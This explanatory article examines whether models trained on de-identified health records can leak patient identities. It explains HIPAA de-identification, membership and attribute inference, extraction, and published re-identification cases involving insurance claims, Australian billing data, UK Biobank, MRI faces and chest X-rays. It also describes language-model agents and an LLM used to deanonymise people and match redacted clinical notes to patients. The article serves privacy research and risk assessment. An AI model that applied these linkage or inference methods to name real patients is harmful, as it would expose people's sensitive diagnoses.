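# Can models trained on anonymised health records leak identifiable patient information?

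## What counts as an anonymised record and as a leak

In everyday use, an anonymised health record is a patient's record from which the hospital has deleted the name, address and other details that directly identify the patient. Hospitals, insurers and research cohorts produce millions of these records, and researchers use them to train models that read X-rays, summarise notes or forecast illness. A trained model may retain some of its training data, so someone who can use the model but has never seen the records could learn something about a particular patient. People who disagree about how often this happens often mean different things by "anonymised" and "leak", so both terms need defining first.

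### What de-identification removes

The more exact term for a record without names and other direct identifiers is "de-identified". The best-known standard for de-identification is the privacy rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Under this rule, a hospital may treat a record as de-identified if a qualified expert certifies that the risk of identification is very small, or if the hospital follows a checklist known as Safe Harbor. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the eCFR (the US government's online text of federal regulations), lists the eighteen kinds of information the hospital must remove under Safe Harbor: names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89; telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses; Social Security numbers; medical record numbers;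 health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers; vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses; fingerprints and other biometrics; full-face photographs; and any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must remove these for the patient and for her relatives, employers and household, and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify her.

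The table shows what happens to the record of an invented patient, Joan Pettifer. Its third column covers a looser American category, the limited data set. A hospital may share a limited data set only for research, public health or health care operations, and only with a recipient who signs an agreement not to identify anyone.

| | Hospital's record | Limited data set | Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
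| Name | Joan Pettifer | – | – |
| Record number | 4471902 | – | – |
| Born | 9 March 1951 | 9 March 1951 | 1951 |
| Home | 12 Mill Road, Eastfield, Vermont, ZIP code beginning 059 | Eastfield, Vermont, full ZIP code | Vermont, 000 |
| Sex | Female | Female | Female |
| Admitted | 3 June 2019 | 3 June 2019 | 2019 |
| Diagnoses | Type 2 diabetes (E11.9), chronic hepatitis C (B18.2) | Same | Same |
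| Medicine | Insulin | Insulin | Insulin |
| Note | "Mrs Pettifer ran the village school until 2011. Daughter Claire drove her in." | Names blank | Names blank; the school is a judgement call |

Joan's ZIP code becomes 000 because no more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares its first three digits. If more people lived there, those three digits would stay. *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, from the US health department (HHS), does not allow a record to keep initials, the last four digits of a Social Security number or the day of a laboratory test. Free text is harder to de-identify because identifiers must be removed wherever they appear, provided someone can recognise them as identifiers. HHS gives the example of "5/97", which might be a date or a ratio. The hospital should also delete the phrase "former president of the State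 University", according to HHS, since that and an age would identify one person. A description of a patient as a village headteacher might well be allowed to stay if the village's name were removed.

Almost all the clinical content stays in the record, because nobody could train a useful model without it. Many research databases also keep more date information than the years Safe Harbor allows. They shift all of a patient's dates by the same random amount, which hides the calendar dates but preserves the order and spacing of events. Joan's year of birth, sex and state are quasi-identifiers, details that identify nobody alone but may do so in combination. A rare diagnosis or an unusual sequence of operations can also be a quasi-identifier.

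HHS acknowledges that a small risk remains even when a hospital does all this properly, but it lets the hospital share the result without restriction or contract. A hospital may have read studies of re-identification, which means tying a de-identified record to a named person, but it does not have to assume that its own recipients could do the same. Safe Harbor is a checklist and does not require the hospital to measure how distinctive the remaining details are. Joan's record passes even if nobody else shares those details, as long as the hospital has not noticed that they could identify her.

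Pseudonymised records are often confused with anonymous ones. A holder pseudonymises a record by replacing the name with a code and keeping the key to that code separate and secure. In *Pseudonymisation*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), classes such a record as personal data for whoever holds the key, though it may be anonymous for a recipient who does not. Data are legally anonymous when nobody could tie them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. The ICO warns in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* that removing direct identifiers is not enough to meet this standard.

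A record that counts as de-identified in the United States can still be personal data in Britain. HIPAA lets a hospital attach a code to a de-identified record so that it can trace the patient later, as long as the code is not derived from the patient's details. A British hospital that held the same record and the key to its code would have pseudonymised data, which it would still have to treat as personal data.

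### The models and the access to them

Researchers train four kinds of model on such records. A diagnostic classifier takes in one patient's data and returns a probability. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, give the example of a model that takes a chest X-ray and returns a 78% chance of pneumonia. Such a model cannot print a record because it outputs only a few numbers. A language model trained on clinical notes produces text, which could in principle include a sentence from a patient's notes.

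A patient-timeline model predicts medical events roughly as a language model predicts words. Given the start of a history, it generates a continuation, though some versions instead turn the history into a list of numbers for other software to use. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as sequences of standard codes for diagnoses, procedures, medicines and laboratory tests, with markers for the time between them. The data contain no free text that might include a surname, but they do record the order and spacing of Joan's medical events. Finally, a synthetic data generator learns the patterns in real records or images and produces artificial ones, which a hospital may publish in place of the originals. An outsider may then have only the artificial data and no access to the model.

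An outsider's level of access to the model matters a good deal. With black-box access, a person can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot inspect its parameters, the internal numbers set by training. Anyone who downloads a published model also has the parameters and can examine how the model's internal units respond to a given patient. Knolle and colleagues regard attackers with the parameters as the larger threat, but left them out of their audit because, they argue, a careful deployment would not expose the parameters. That reasoning is fair for a hospital's own diagnostic service but less so for research models, which developers often publish whole. Knolle and colleagues themselves attacked two chest X-ray models from an open-source library.

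### Four kinds of leak

Researchers call any attempt to extract training data from a model an attack, regardless of who makes it or why. Attacks differ in how much they disclose.

The mildest leak is membership disclosure, in which an attacker works out that a particular patient's record was in the training data. This tells the attacker almost nothing if the data covered everyone who visited a large hospital, but it can also reveal a diagnosis. Knolle and colleagues describe a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so learning that someone was included reveals that they had it.

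Attribute inference goes further. The attacker already knows some facts about Joan and uses the model to work out another, such as her hepatitis C. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025) describes one way to do this with a series of membership tests. The attacker tests whether the training data included a record with Joan's details and hepatitis C, then one with her details and HIV, and infers the value that passes.

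A partial record is more serious still, because the model's output gives the attacker several facts about Joan that they did not have, such as a run of admissions and prescriptions. The most serious leak is the whole record. Getting a model to output all or part of its training records is called extraction, and Knolle and colleagues note that other researchers have already extracted complete items from general language models and image generators.

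An attacker who can tell accurately enough whether a record was in the training data can sometimes reconstruct the training records. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks that rebuild training data, treats reconstruction as the stronger attack, but says membership tests could in theory achieve it if the attacker had a candidate list containing all the real records and never misjudged one. In *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, Levi (2026) proved a result of this kind for any learning algorithm. The proof requires the membership test's false alarm rate to shrink in proportion to 1/n² for a training set of n records. With 10,000 patients, that means something like one false alarm in a hundred million tries, or fewer. The proof also lets the attacker design the population the records come from, which no real attacker of a hospital model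 can do.

Domingo-Ferrer points out that testing every possible record is like guessing a cryptographic key, and is hopeless once a record holds 64 bits of information or more. In Joan's case, a hundred birth years, two sexes, fifty states and any four diagnoses out of about 70,000 codes make roughly 10²² combinations, well above 2⁶⁴. An attacker could try the most likely combinations first, but would then mostly find ordinary patients, who have less to lose than unusual ones. This argument applies only to attackers who must guess, and a model that generates text or timelines may simply output the record.

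### From the model to a name

For any of these leaks to identify a patient, someone must extract information specific to that patient's record from the model and link it to a name, and either step can fail.

Suppose a patient-timeline model outputs the exact history of Joan, a woman born in 1951 who lives in Vermont and has type 2 diabetes and hepatitis C. The model has memorised her record, meaning that it has retained something specific to her rather than a pattern that many patients share. The record has been extracted, but a reader learns nothing about Joan from it. Dozens of women may fit the description, and the reader cannot tell that the record is real, because such models also produce plausible histories that belong to no one. Domingo-Ferrer makes the same objection to reconstruction attacks generally, since an attacker without the training data has no firm criterion for deciding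 that an output came from it.

Now suppose a neighbour knows Joan's name, her age and that she injects insulin. The neighbour enters the age and the insulin, and the model returns diabetes. This time the neighbour knew the name from the start, but the result reveals nothing from Joan's record, because the model would have returned the same for almost anyone on insulin.

Both steps succeed if the neighbour also remembers that Joan went into hospital after a fall and again three weeks later for a hip operation, and the model continues that sequence with hepatitis C because it has memorised her timeline. A fall and a hip operation do not suggest hepatitis. The neighbour already knew the history was Joan's and learned the diagnosis from the model.

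Linking a record to a name requires outside information, and how much depends on the patient. The ICO gives a hypothetical example of a table of six Covid-19 admissions in south London from the first week of the pandemic, in which only one patient is in their twenties. The patient's age singles out their row without naming them, but a news report about an unusually young patient might reveal who they are.

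A membership attack tests whether a known person's record was in the training data, but Domingo-Ferrer argues that a positive result often does not show that the record is theirs. In his example, Alice uses the few details she knows about her neighbour Neil to test whether he was in the training data. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record she detects may belong to another man with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his. This objection is good when the attacker knows only an age and a postcode, but weak when the attacker has Neil's own X-ray or a long list of his medical events with the time between them, because no other man has the same one. Such an attacker already knows most of what the record contains, however, so membership may be all that is left to learn.

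### Held-out patients and the AUC

The neighbour's result about Joan's diabetes was correct but was not a leak, because a model that has learned that insulin implies diabetes will also be right about people whose records it was never trained on. Tonekaboni and colleagues use tuberculosis to illustrate the difference between a general inference and a leak. A model should infer tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data.

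Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested how much of the success of earlier attribute attacks came from this effect. Statisticians use imputation to fill gaps in surveys. Given the known facts v about a person, they choose the value t of the missing fact with the highest probability Pr[t | v]. This needs no access to the model under attack. On census data and Texas hospital records, the existing attacks did no better than imputation, and in three of four settings, three of them did no better than always guessing the most common value.

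Their results also depend heavily on what the attacker knows beforehand. The attacker tried to pick out Hispanic patients in the Texas records and was scored on the share of its hundred most confident guesses that were right.

| Comparable records the attacker already has | Without the model | Black-box access | With the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

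Attackers with very little data gained a lot from the model, while those with plenty gained almost nothing. The gain came mostly from general patterns in the population, which exposed patients outside the training data just as much. Jayaraman and Evans cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who holds that this should also count as a privacy risk. Joan might agree, since she wouldn't want a stranger to guess correctly that she has hepatitis, whatever the guess was based on. But keeping her record out of the training data would not have prevented this, and de-identification is irrelevant to it.

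Researchers can separate memorisation from ordinary prediction by comparing patients in the training data with held-out patients, who are similar people whose records they kept out of training. In an invented example, a model given part of each patient's history supplies the right sensitive diagnosis for 300 of 1,000 training patients. If it also does so for 295 of 1,000 held-out patients, nearly all of its success is ordinary prediction. If it does so for only 100 held-out patients, the 200 extra correct diagnoses among training patients are good evidence of memorisation. The comparison works only if the groups are alike, because a difference in age or hospital can produce a gap by itself.

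Researchers usually report such comparisons as an AUC (area under the curve). For a diagnostic test, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a membership attack, it is the chance that a record from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. An AUC of 0.9 is good for a diagnostic model, but for an attack it means that the model responds very differently to the records it was trained on.

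An average AUC can hide a lot. Knolle and colleagues therefore computed one for each record, by training 200 models on random subsets of the patients, so that about half the models had included any given record and half had not. They then compared the models' confidence about that record, using

AUC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)),

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (on a log-odds scale) among models trained on the record, m₀ and s₀ are the same among the other models, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is about 0.92. Now imagine that one patient in a hundred has an AUC of 0.99 and the other ninety-nine have 0.5. The average is 0.505, which looks like guessing, though for that one patient the attack hardly ever fails.

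A good AUC can also overstate what an attacker learns, because it ignores how rare members are. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 people were in the training data, and an attack correctly flags half of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 500 members and 990 non-members, so about two thirds of its flags are wrong.

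## Patients identified in released health records

The most direct evidence that de-identified records can be linked to names comes from people who have done it. Most were researchers or journalists working with records that a government, an insurer or a research cohort had released, sometimes by accident. An attacker who extracted a de-identified record from a model would also have to link it to a name. One success proves that this is possible, but judging how often it would work on other patients also requires knowing how many people the researcher looked for and how the matches were checked.

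### Governor Weld and the newspaper patients

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission of Massachusetts released insurance claims on about 135,000 patients with their names removed. The records still included each patient's full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list of the city of Cambridge for $20. It gave the same three details alongside names, and she used it to identify the record of the state's governor, William Weld. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) recount the case in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. Joan Pettifer's limited data set contains the same three details, though her Safe Harbor record does not.

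Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, doubts that the voter list alone could have identified Weld's record. The list omits unregistered people, so an unregistered man with Weld's birth date might have lived in the same ZIP code. According to Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*, Barth-Jones put the chance that the record was Weld's at only two thirds. Press reports confirmed the match, because they gave the date of a hospital stay of Weld's, the hospital and the tests he had there. Sweeney replied that she had not needed them, because ZIP code, birth date and sex together are unique for most Americans. That is a fair answer if a probable match is enough for the attacker. But Sweeney was looking for one particular man, and newspapers report few patients' hospital tests.

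Sweeney later matched de-identified hospital records from Washington, one of 33 American states that shared or sold such records, to newspaper stories in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*. The stories were from 2011 and contained the word "hospitalized". They often gave a patient's name, home and reason for admission, such as a car crash or an assault. In 35 of 81 cases (43%) the details fitted exactly one hospital record, and a reporter confirmed matches by contacting the patients, according to Data Privacy Lab's *Re-Identification of Washington State's Health Data*. The state then restricted the fields she had used.

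The 43% is a share of the people Sweeney looked for, who were unusual because newspapers had reported their hospital stays. Sweeney's group points out that employers and lenders often know similar details about their staff and debtors. The figure is a reasonable guide to what the old Washington data would have revealed to someone with that knowledge, but a poor guide to what a stranger could have learned from a name alone.

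### The Australian claims data

In August 2016 the Australian health department published online the medical and pharmaceutical bills of about 2.9 million people, 10% of the population, from 1984 to 2014. It had encrypted patients' and doctors' identity numbers, removed some rare events and shifted every date by up to two weeks. Each patient's record still included their year of birth, sex and state, and a list of dated services and prescriptions.

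*Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes two attacks on the release. In September 2016 the team worked out how the department had encrypted the doctors' numbers and reversed the encryption, which did not identify any patients. The department took the data down. The team then searched for patients using publicly available facts, without needing to decrypt anything.

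Teague first looked for her own record. The data included 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Only 59 of them had children in the same two years as she did, and 23 of those lived in her state. When she added her children's exact birthdays, allowing for the shifted dates, no records matched. She was not in the sample, but if she had been, the kind of facts found on a Wikipedia page would have been enough to single out her record.

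The team ran 43 searches of this kind, using news stories and online biographies of well-known mothers, professional footballers with reported injuries, and politicians whose operations had made the news. Seven searches each returned one matching record. A single match in a 10% sample may be the wrong person, because the right one may be among the 90% left out. The team checked for this with a second government dataset, which counted each kind of service by month, state and age group across the whole population.

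In one search, the sample had one record that fitted the patient, an operation dated 10 May. The population figures listed just one such operation in May for the patient's sex, state and age group, but there had been two more in April, and the date-shifting could have moved either of them to 10 May. The chance that the match was wrong was therefore at most two thirds. For two other operations, the upper limits were 80% and 90%. The team could have calculated much lower limits by assuming that the other patients' ages and operation dates were random, but it rejected that assumption because those patients might have been the same age as the one it sought. The population figures also exposed a false match. The team had been fairly confident that it had found Senator Cory Bernardi through a tuberculosis test, until the figures showed four such tests in his state and age group at that time.

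Culnane and colleagues concluded that three or four of the seven matches were probably right. Only about one Australian in ten was in the data, so if each of the 43 searches was for a different person, about four of those people would be expected to be there. The comparison is crude because the numbers are so small, but it suggests that the searches found most of the people they were looking for who were in the data. Someone with records for the full population could have identified considerably more people.

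According to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), by the same team, Australia's privacy regulator responded by declaring that the patients were "not reasonably identifiable", and the attorney general tried and failed to make re-identification a crime.

### One volunteer in UK Biobank

UK Biobank is a research cohort holding genetic, health and lifestyle data on half a million British volunteers. In March 2026 the *Guardian* reported that researchers had accidentally posted parts of these data on public websites along with their code. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants. According to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026), a volunteer who agreed to help the newspaper test the exposure gave a reporter her month and year of birth and the details of one major operation,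 which the reporter used to find her hospital diagnoses.

Sir Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, wrote to participants that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had chosen to supply the information. He argued that anyone else trying to identify a participant would need "specific, matching information from another source" that they knew to be about that person. He accepted that some risk would always remain, but said that in 14 years UK Biobank had seen no evidence of anybody identifying a participant against their will.

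Rocher and Morley replied to him in the BMJ with *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*. They pointed out that the newspaper had needed only two easily known facts, and that research had already shown that individual records are often unique in such datasets, even incomplete ones. They added that this is why, under British law, de-identification alone does not determine how much protection data need.

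Collins is right that the match depended on outside information, as did Sweeney's and every other case in which someone has put a name to a record. The risk depends on who has that information, and a participant's relatives, colleagues and former partners will often know the month she was born and that she had a kidney removed. The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but a curious colleague would search without consent. The lack of known victims is also weak evidence of safety, because someone who looks up an acquaintance in a downloaded file leaves no trace at UK Biobank.

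Collins could have pressed harder on one limit of the test, which is that the reporter knew the woman was a participant. An outsider usually would not know this, and so could not be sure that a single matching record was hers. The test also covered only one person, so it gives no success rate. In June, the chair of the cohort's oversight committee wrote in a report from UK Biobank (2026) that the data given to researchers contain no "indirectly identifiable information". Even with the test's limits, the *Guardian*'s result is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the committee means something very narrow by the phrase.

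### Faces, ribs and retinas

An MRI scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, so software can rebuild the patient's face from it. Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, rebuilt faces from the scans of 84 people. They also took five photographs of each person and used Microsoft's face-recognition service to rank the scans by how well they matched the photographs. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, report that the right scan came first for 70 of the 84 people (83%) and in the top five for 80. In a follow-up with 157 people and a newer version of the software, the right scan came first for 97%.

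Microsoft has since restricted access to this service, so Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues repeated the experiment on 182 people with free software in *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re-identification of Imaging Research Participants* (2025). The software still ranked the correct scan first 58–59% of the time.

Before publishing head scans, researchers usually run a program that removes or blurs the face. In the follow-up by Schwarz and colleagues, three common programs reduced the match rate to 3–10%, but it rose to 28–38% when the team replaced the missing face with an average one. *Assessment of Defacing Techniques on Medical Images for Radiation Therapy* reports AUCs for matching brain MRIs with and without the face, ranging from 0.59 for one program, which is close to guessing, to 0.94 for another.

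All these experiments used a small set of scans, and everyone photographed was known to have a scan in the set. Jwa and colleagues simulated the effect of enlarging the set. They generated artificial people with 1,000 random features each, added enough noise to reproduce the match rates that Schwarz's team got with 157 people, and then increased the number of people. The larger groups correspond to parts of Pittsburgh's population, from which a local study might have recruited.

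| People the scan could belong to | Face removed | Face removed, average face put back |
|---|---|---|
| 157 (the experiment) | 9.6% | 37.6% |
| 6,500 (Black women aged 25–29) | 0.8% | 8.6% |
| 70,000 (women aged 25–29) | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 865,000 (adults aged 20–49) | 0.03% | 0.6% |

The simulation gives good reason to doubt that a stranger could identify people from their scans in bulk. However, it covers only scans with the face removed, and it models faces as sets of random numbers, which real faces are not. It also assumes that the attacker has to search a whole city, whereas someone who knows that a colleague took part in the study only has to search that study's scans.

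A chest X-ray can be nearly as identifying as a face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a neural network on a public American collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The network scores how likely two X-rays are to show the same person. Its AUC was 0.994 on 100,000 pairs of images from patients it had not seen in training, where half of the pairs showed the same person. It relied mainly on the shape of the ribs and lungs, and it recognised 86% of same-person pairs taken twelve years apart.

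That AUC somewhat overstates how well the attack works. At its normal setting, the network wrongly matched about 1.8% of pairs of X-rays from different people. At that rate, comparing one patient's X-ray with the whole collection would produce about 2,000 false matches, while a typical patient has only three or four images there. Ranking the images by similarity works much better. With a second network built for ranking, the closest image came from the same patient 99.6% of the time, and 94% and 88% of the time on two other collections that the network had never seen. However, ranking always returns a closest image, even when the patient is not in the collection.

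The attacker must also start with a named X-ray, which Packhäuser and colleagues suggest could come from a stolen CD or a clinic leak. The attacker could then find the same patient in the public collection and read the diagnoses attached to the other images. The researchers did not name any patients in their experiment.

More recent work uses foundation models, which developers train on huge collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. In March 2026 Rui Santos and colleagues published a commentary on other people's experiments in *npj Digital Medicine*, though the press described it as a new study. Reports of its main figure conflict. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* says the commentary gives re-identification rates of up to 94% from retinal images, while AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* gives 94% as the accuracy with which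 models predicted traits such as age or sex. The difference matters because knowing that a retina belongs to a woman of 60 does not identify her. Santos and colleagues make that point themselves, and argue that naming a patient would normally take deliberate effort and a good deal of other data.

Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Eye-dentity*, trained a small classifier to recognise retinal scans of the same person from the numerical features that foundation models compute, both on one scanner and across different ones. According to the paper's title, the models make re-identification possible. In this work and in Packhäuser's, the attacker uses a model to compare two images. Neither experiment tests whether a model reveals information about the patients it was trained on.

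### Matching by language models

Sweeney and the Melbourne team read news stories themselves and turned them into searches. Language models can now do much of that work. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes agents that start from an anonymous online profile, search the web, list candidates and reason about which one fits, all without human help. The experiments used accounts on sites such as Reddit, so they are not direct evidence about hospital records. They are still relevant because the time needed to gather outside information has been one of the practical protections for patients who are not well known.

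Morris (2024), in *DIRI*, ran clinical notes from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York through three programs that remove identifying details, then used a language model to try to match each redacted note to its patient. The model picked the right patient for 9% of notes even after the best of the three programs had masked every identifier it found.

Details like Joan's village school, which a redaction program can easily miss, may explain some of these matches. The 9% comes from one medical centre and depends on the patient information the model had to match against. An outsider would first have to get comparable information, and could not check the results against the hospital's own answers. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the same test would probably give a higher figure today.

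### Success rates and their denominators

El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 to estimate how often such attacks succeed. They found 14 attacks that had identified people, six of them on health data. On average, the attackers correctly identified 26% of records across all the attacks and 34% in the health datasets. The health estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 74%.

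An average success rate mixes results from people who tried to name everyone with results from people who wanted a single example. An expert witness in a court case identified 18 of 20 people in a cancer registry, and researchers in a separate study identified 79% of 550. Sweeney's identification of Weld counts as one record out of 135,000, a success rate of practically zero, although she was looking only for him.

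More importantly, the review found that only two of the 14 attacks were on data de-identified to a recognised standard, and only one of those two involved health records. In that study, which HHS commissioned, researchers correctly identified two of 15,000 records that met Safe Harbor, or 0.013%. El Emam and colleagues concluded that the published attacks mostly show what happens to badly de-identified data, and that the evidence was too limited to say how well proper de-identification works. All four have a professional interest in the matter because they advise governments and companies on de-identification. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, a fact the original article had not disclosed.

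Their criticism of the older attacks is sound, but the 0.013% figure does not apply to the records in the Australian and UK Biobank cases. Those records kept far more detail about dates than Safe Harbor allows, and the searchers used those dates. Researchers who train patient-timeline models have good reasons to want the same detail. The figure also does not cover doctors' notes, because none of the six health attacks involved clinical text, as *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* points out.

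Published attacks are also a skewed sample. El Emam and colleagues suspect that researchers rarely publish failed attacks, which would make the averages too high. Successes can also stay hidden when the attacker has something to gain, as in their anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find out which of his borrowers were in a cancer registry.

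## Estimates of how distinctive a health record is

Because published attacks are a skewed sample, researchers also count how many people share a given set of details. They can do this for a whole country without trying to identify anybody. A person who shares the details with nobody else is unique, and an attacker who knows them can be sure that a record containing them is hers.

### ZIP code, sex and date of birth

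Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated that 87% of Americans probably had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The figure was 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and 18% with county.

Sweeney used 1990 census counts of how many people in each age group lived in each ZIP code. The group aged 19 to 24 covers six years, which gives 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 possible combinations of birth date and sex. She counted everyone in that group as likely to be unique if the ZIP code had no more than 4,380 of them, and no one if it had more. This rule can overcount or undercount. If 4,380 people fell at random into the 4,380 combinations, only about 37% would share theirs with no one else. With 5,000 people, about 32% would still be unique, but the rule would count none of them.

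Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got much lower figures of 63% for the 2000 census and 61% for the 1990 census. He had counts for each sex and single year of age in every ZIP code, and assumed that births fall evenly over the year. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and year of birth, the fraction with a unique birthday within that group is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. For n = 200, the median for people under 50, this is 58%. Golle could not explain why his results differed from Sweeney's because he lacked details of her method, but he suspected the coarse age groups in the 1990 data. Her all-or-nothing rule probably accounts for much of the difference, so Golle's figures are safer to use.

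| Share of Americans unique by sex and… | With ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year of birth | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date of birth | 63.3% | 14.8% |

Removing the day of birth protects most people. Joan Pettifer's limited data set, which keeps the day, probably singles her out, but her Safe Harbor record almost certainly does not. Golle found that the risk is fairly flat up to age 50 and then rises quickly, and he advised much greater care with the medical data of elderly people. The men hardest to single out in his data were 21-year-olds at Camp Pendleton, a Marine Corps base in California, each of whom shared his details with 4,099 others.

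### The chance that a match is the right person

Most released files cover only some of the population, and some data holders argue that this protects the people in them. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) imagine an insurer that publishes de-identified records of 1,000 people, 1% of its Californian customers. John Doe's employer finds one record that matches his sex, ZIP code, birth date and breast cancer diagnosis, and it shows that treatment has failed. The insurer replies that the record could belong to one of its 99,000 other customers.

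Whether this is a good reply depends on how many other people fit the description. Rocher and colleagues estimate that from the sample alone, in four steps:

1. They estimate how common each value of each attribute is in the population from how often it appears in the sample.
2. They measure how closely each pair of attributes goes together. Breast cancer and sex are strongly related, so multiplying the share of men by the share of people with breast cancer would give far too many men with the disease.
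3. They combine these results in a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that treats each attribute as a bell curve cut into slices and links the curves by their correlations. Fifteen attributes need only 105 correlations, so a small sample is enough to fit the model.
4. They use the model to calculate p, the probability that a randomly chosen person has exactly Doe's combination of values.

In a population of n people, the chance that nobody else shares Doe's combination is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that a match is correct is

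κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np).

This second formula averages the chance that a match is right over the number of other people who might share his details. A match is certain to be right if there are no others, has a one in two chance if there is one, and a one in three chance if there are two. For Governor Weld, the first formula gives 58%. The second gives 77%, somewhat higher than the two thirds that Barth-Jones allowed. If the insurance records had also listed the number of children, Weld's having five would have raised the 77% to 99.8%.

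Rocher and colleagues tested the method on 210 populations built from census and survey data, including a Turkish population register that had leaked online. They fitted the model to 1% of each population and checked its predictions against the rest. When it put a person's chance of being unique above 95%, it was wrong about one time in fifteen. An attacker could use the same method to decide which matches to trust.

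Their best-known result is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, although they calculated this figure for Massachusetts. It applies only if the dataset contains all 15 attributes and the attacker knows them all exactly. No more than 96% of people were unique in any test population, so the 99.98% figure is an extrapolation, though the difference hardly matters to a patient. Hospitals rarely record some of the attributes they examined, such as how many cars a household has. The model also assumes that the released file is a random sample, which hospital patients are not, although the researchers suggest fitting the model to census data first.

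### One operation among 413,000 people

A hospital record has few demographic details but many medical ones. The *Guardian* identified its UK Biobank volunteer from her month and year of birth and one major operation, and simple arithmetic shows why that could work.

Suppose a file about the size of the exposed one covers 413,000 people, spread evenly across 30 birth years, 12 birth months and two sexes. Each of the 720 groups would have about 570 people. If one person in 5,000 had a given operation in a given month, then on average about 0.1 other people in the volunteer's group would match her (570/5,000), and there would be about an 89% chance that nobody else did.

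The even spread and the rate of one in 5,000 are assumptions. If only women have the operation, the rate among them doubles and so does the number of likely matches. The result also depends heavily on how precisely the attacker knows the date.

| What the attacker knows about the operation's date | Others who match, on average | Chance that nobody else matches |
|---|---|---|
| The month | 0.11 | 89% |
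| The month, give or take one | 0.34 | 71% |
| Only the year | 1.4 | 25% |

All these figures assume that the attacker knows she is in the file. If he doesn't, and the file covers one in fifty people of her generation, her group of 570 represents 28,500 people in the country, of whom about six others would have had the operation that month. Even if he finds only one matching record, the chance that it is hers is about one in seven.

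The insurer's objection therefore holds if the attacker is a stranger, but it fails if the attacker is a colleague who knows that she volunteered. It also weakens quickly as the attacker learns more about her. If the attacker also knows she has a condition that affects one person in 100, the expected number of other people who match falls from six to about 0.06, and a single match is very probably hers even if the attacker did not know she was a participant.

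### k-anonymity

Data holders can guard against such matches by making a file k-anonymous, meaning that every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 others. If the file in the example contained only sex and month and year of birth, k would be about 570. Adding the month of the operation would make most people who had it unique in the file. If the holder gave only the years of birth and of the operation, each person would match about 16 others on average. Some groups would still be too small, and the holder would have to merge or delete them.

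This works for one operation, but a patient's timeline may contain dozens of dated events, and the holder cannot know which ones a neighbour remembers. A patient with 30 events has 4,060 possible sets of three, and at least k − 1 other patients would have to share each set. To guarantee that, the holder would have to blur dates and diagnoses until whole histories looked the same, which would remove most of what a patient-timeline model learns from. k-anonymity can also fail even when the groups are large enough. If all 17 matching patients have hepatitis C, the attacker learns the diagnosis without knowing which record is the patient's.

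Uniqueness can be a misleading measure for a similar reason. If every record in a file matched exactly one other, nobody would be unique, but an attacker would still guess right half the time. Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing*, therefore estimate the average chance of a correct match in two kinds of attack. The attacker either picks a record and looks for its owner in the population, or picks a person and looks for their record.

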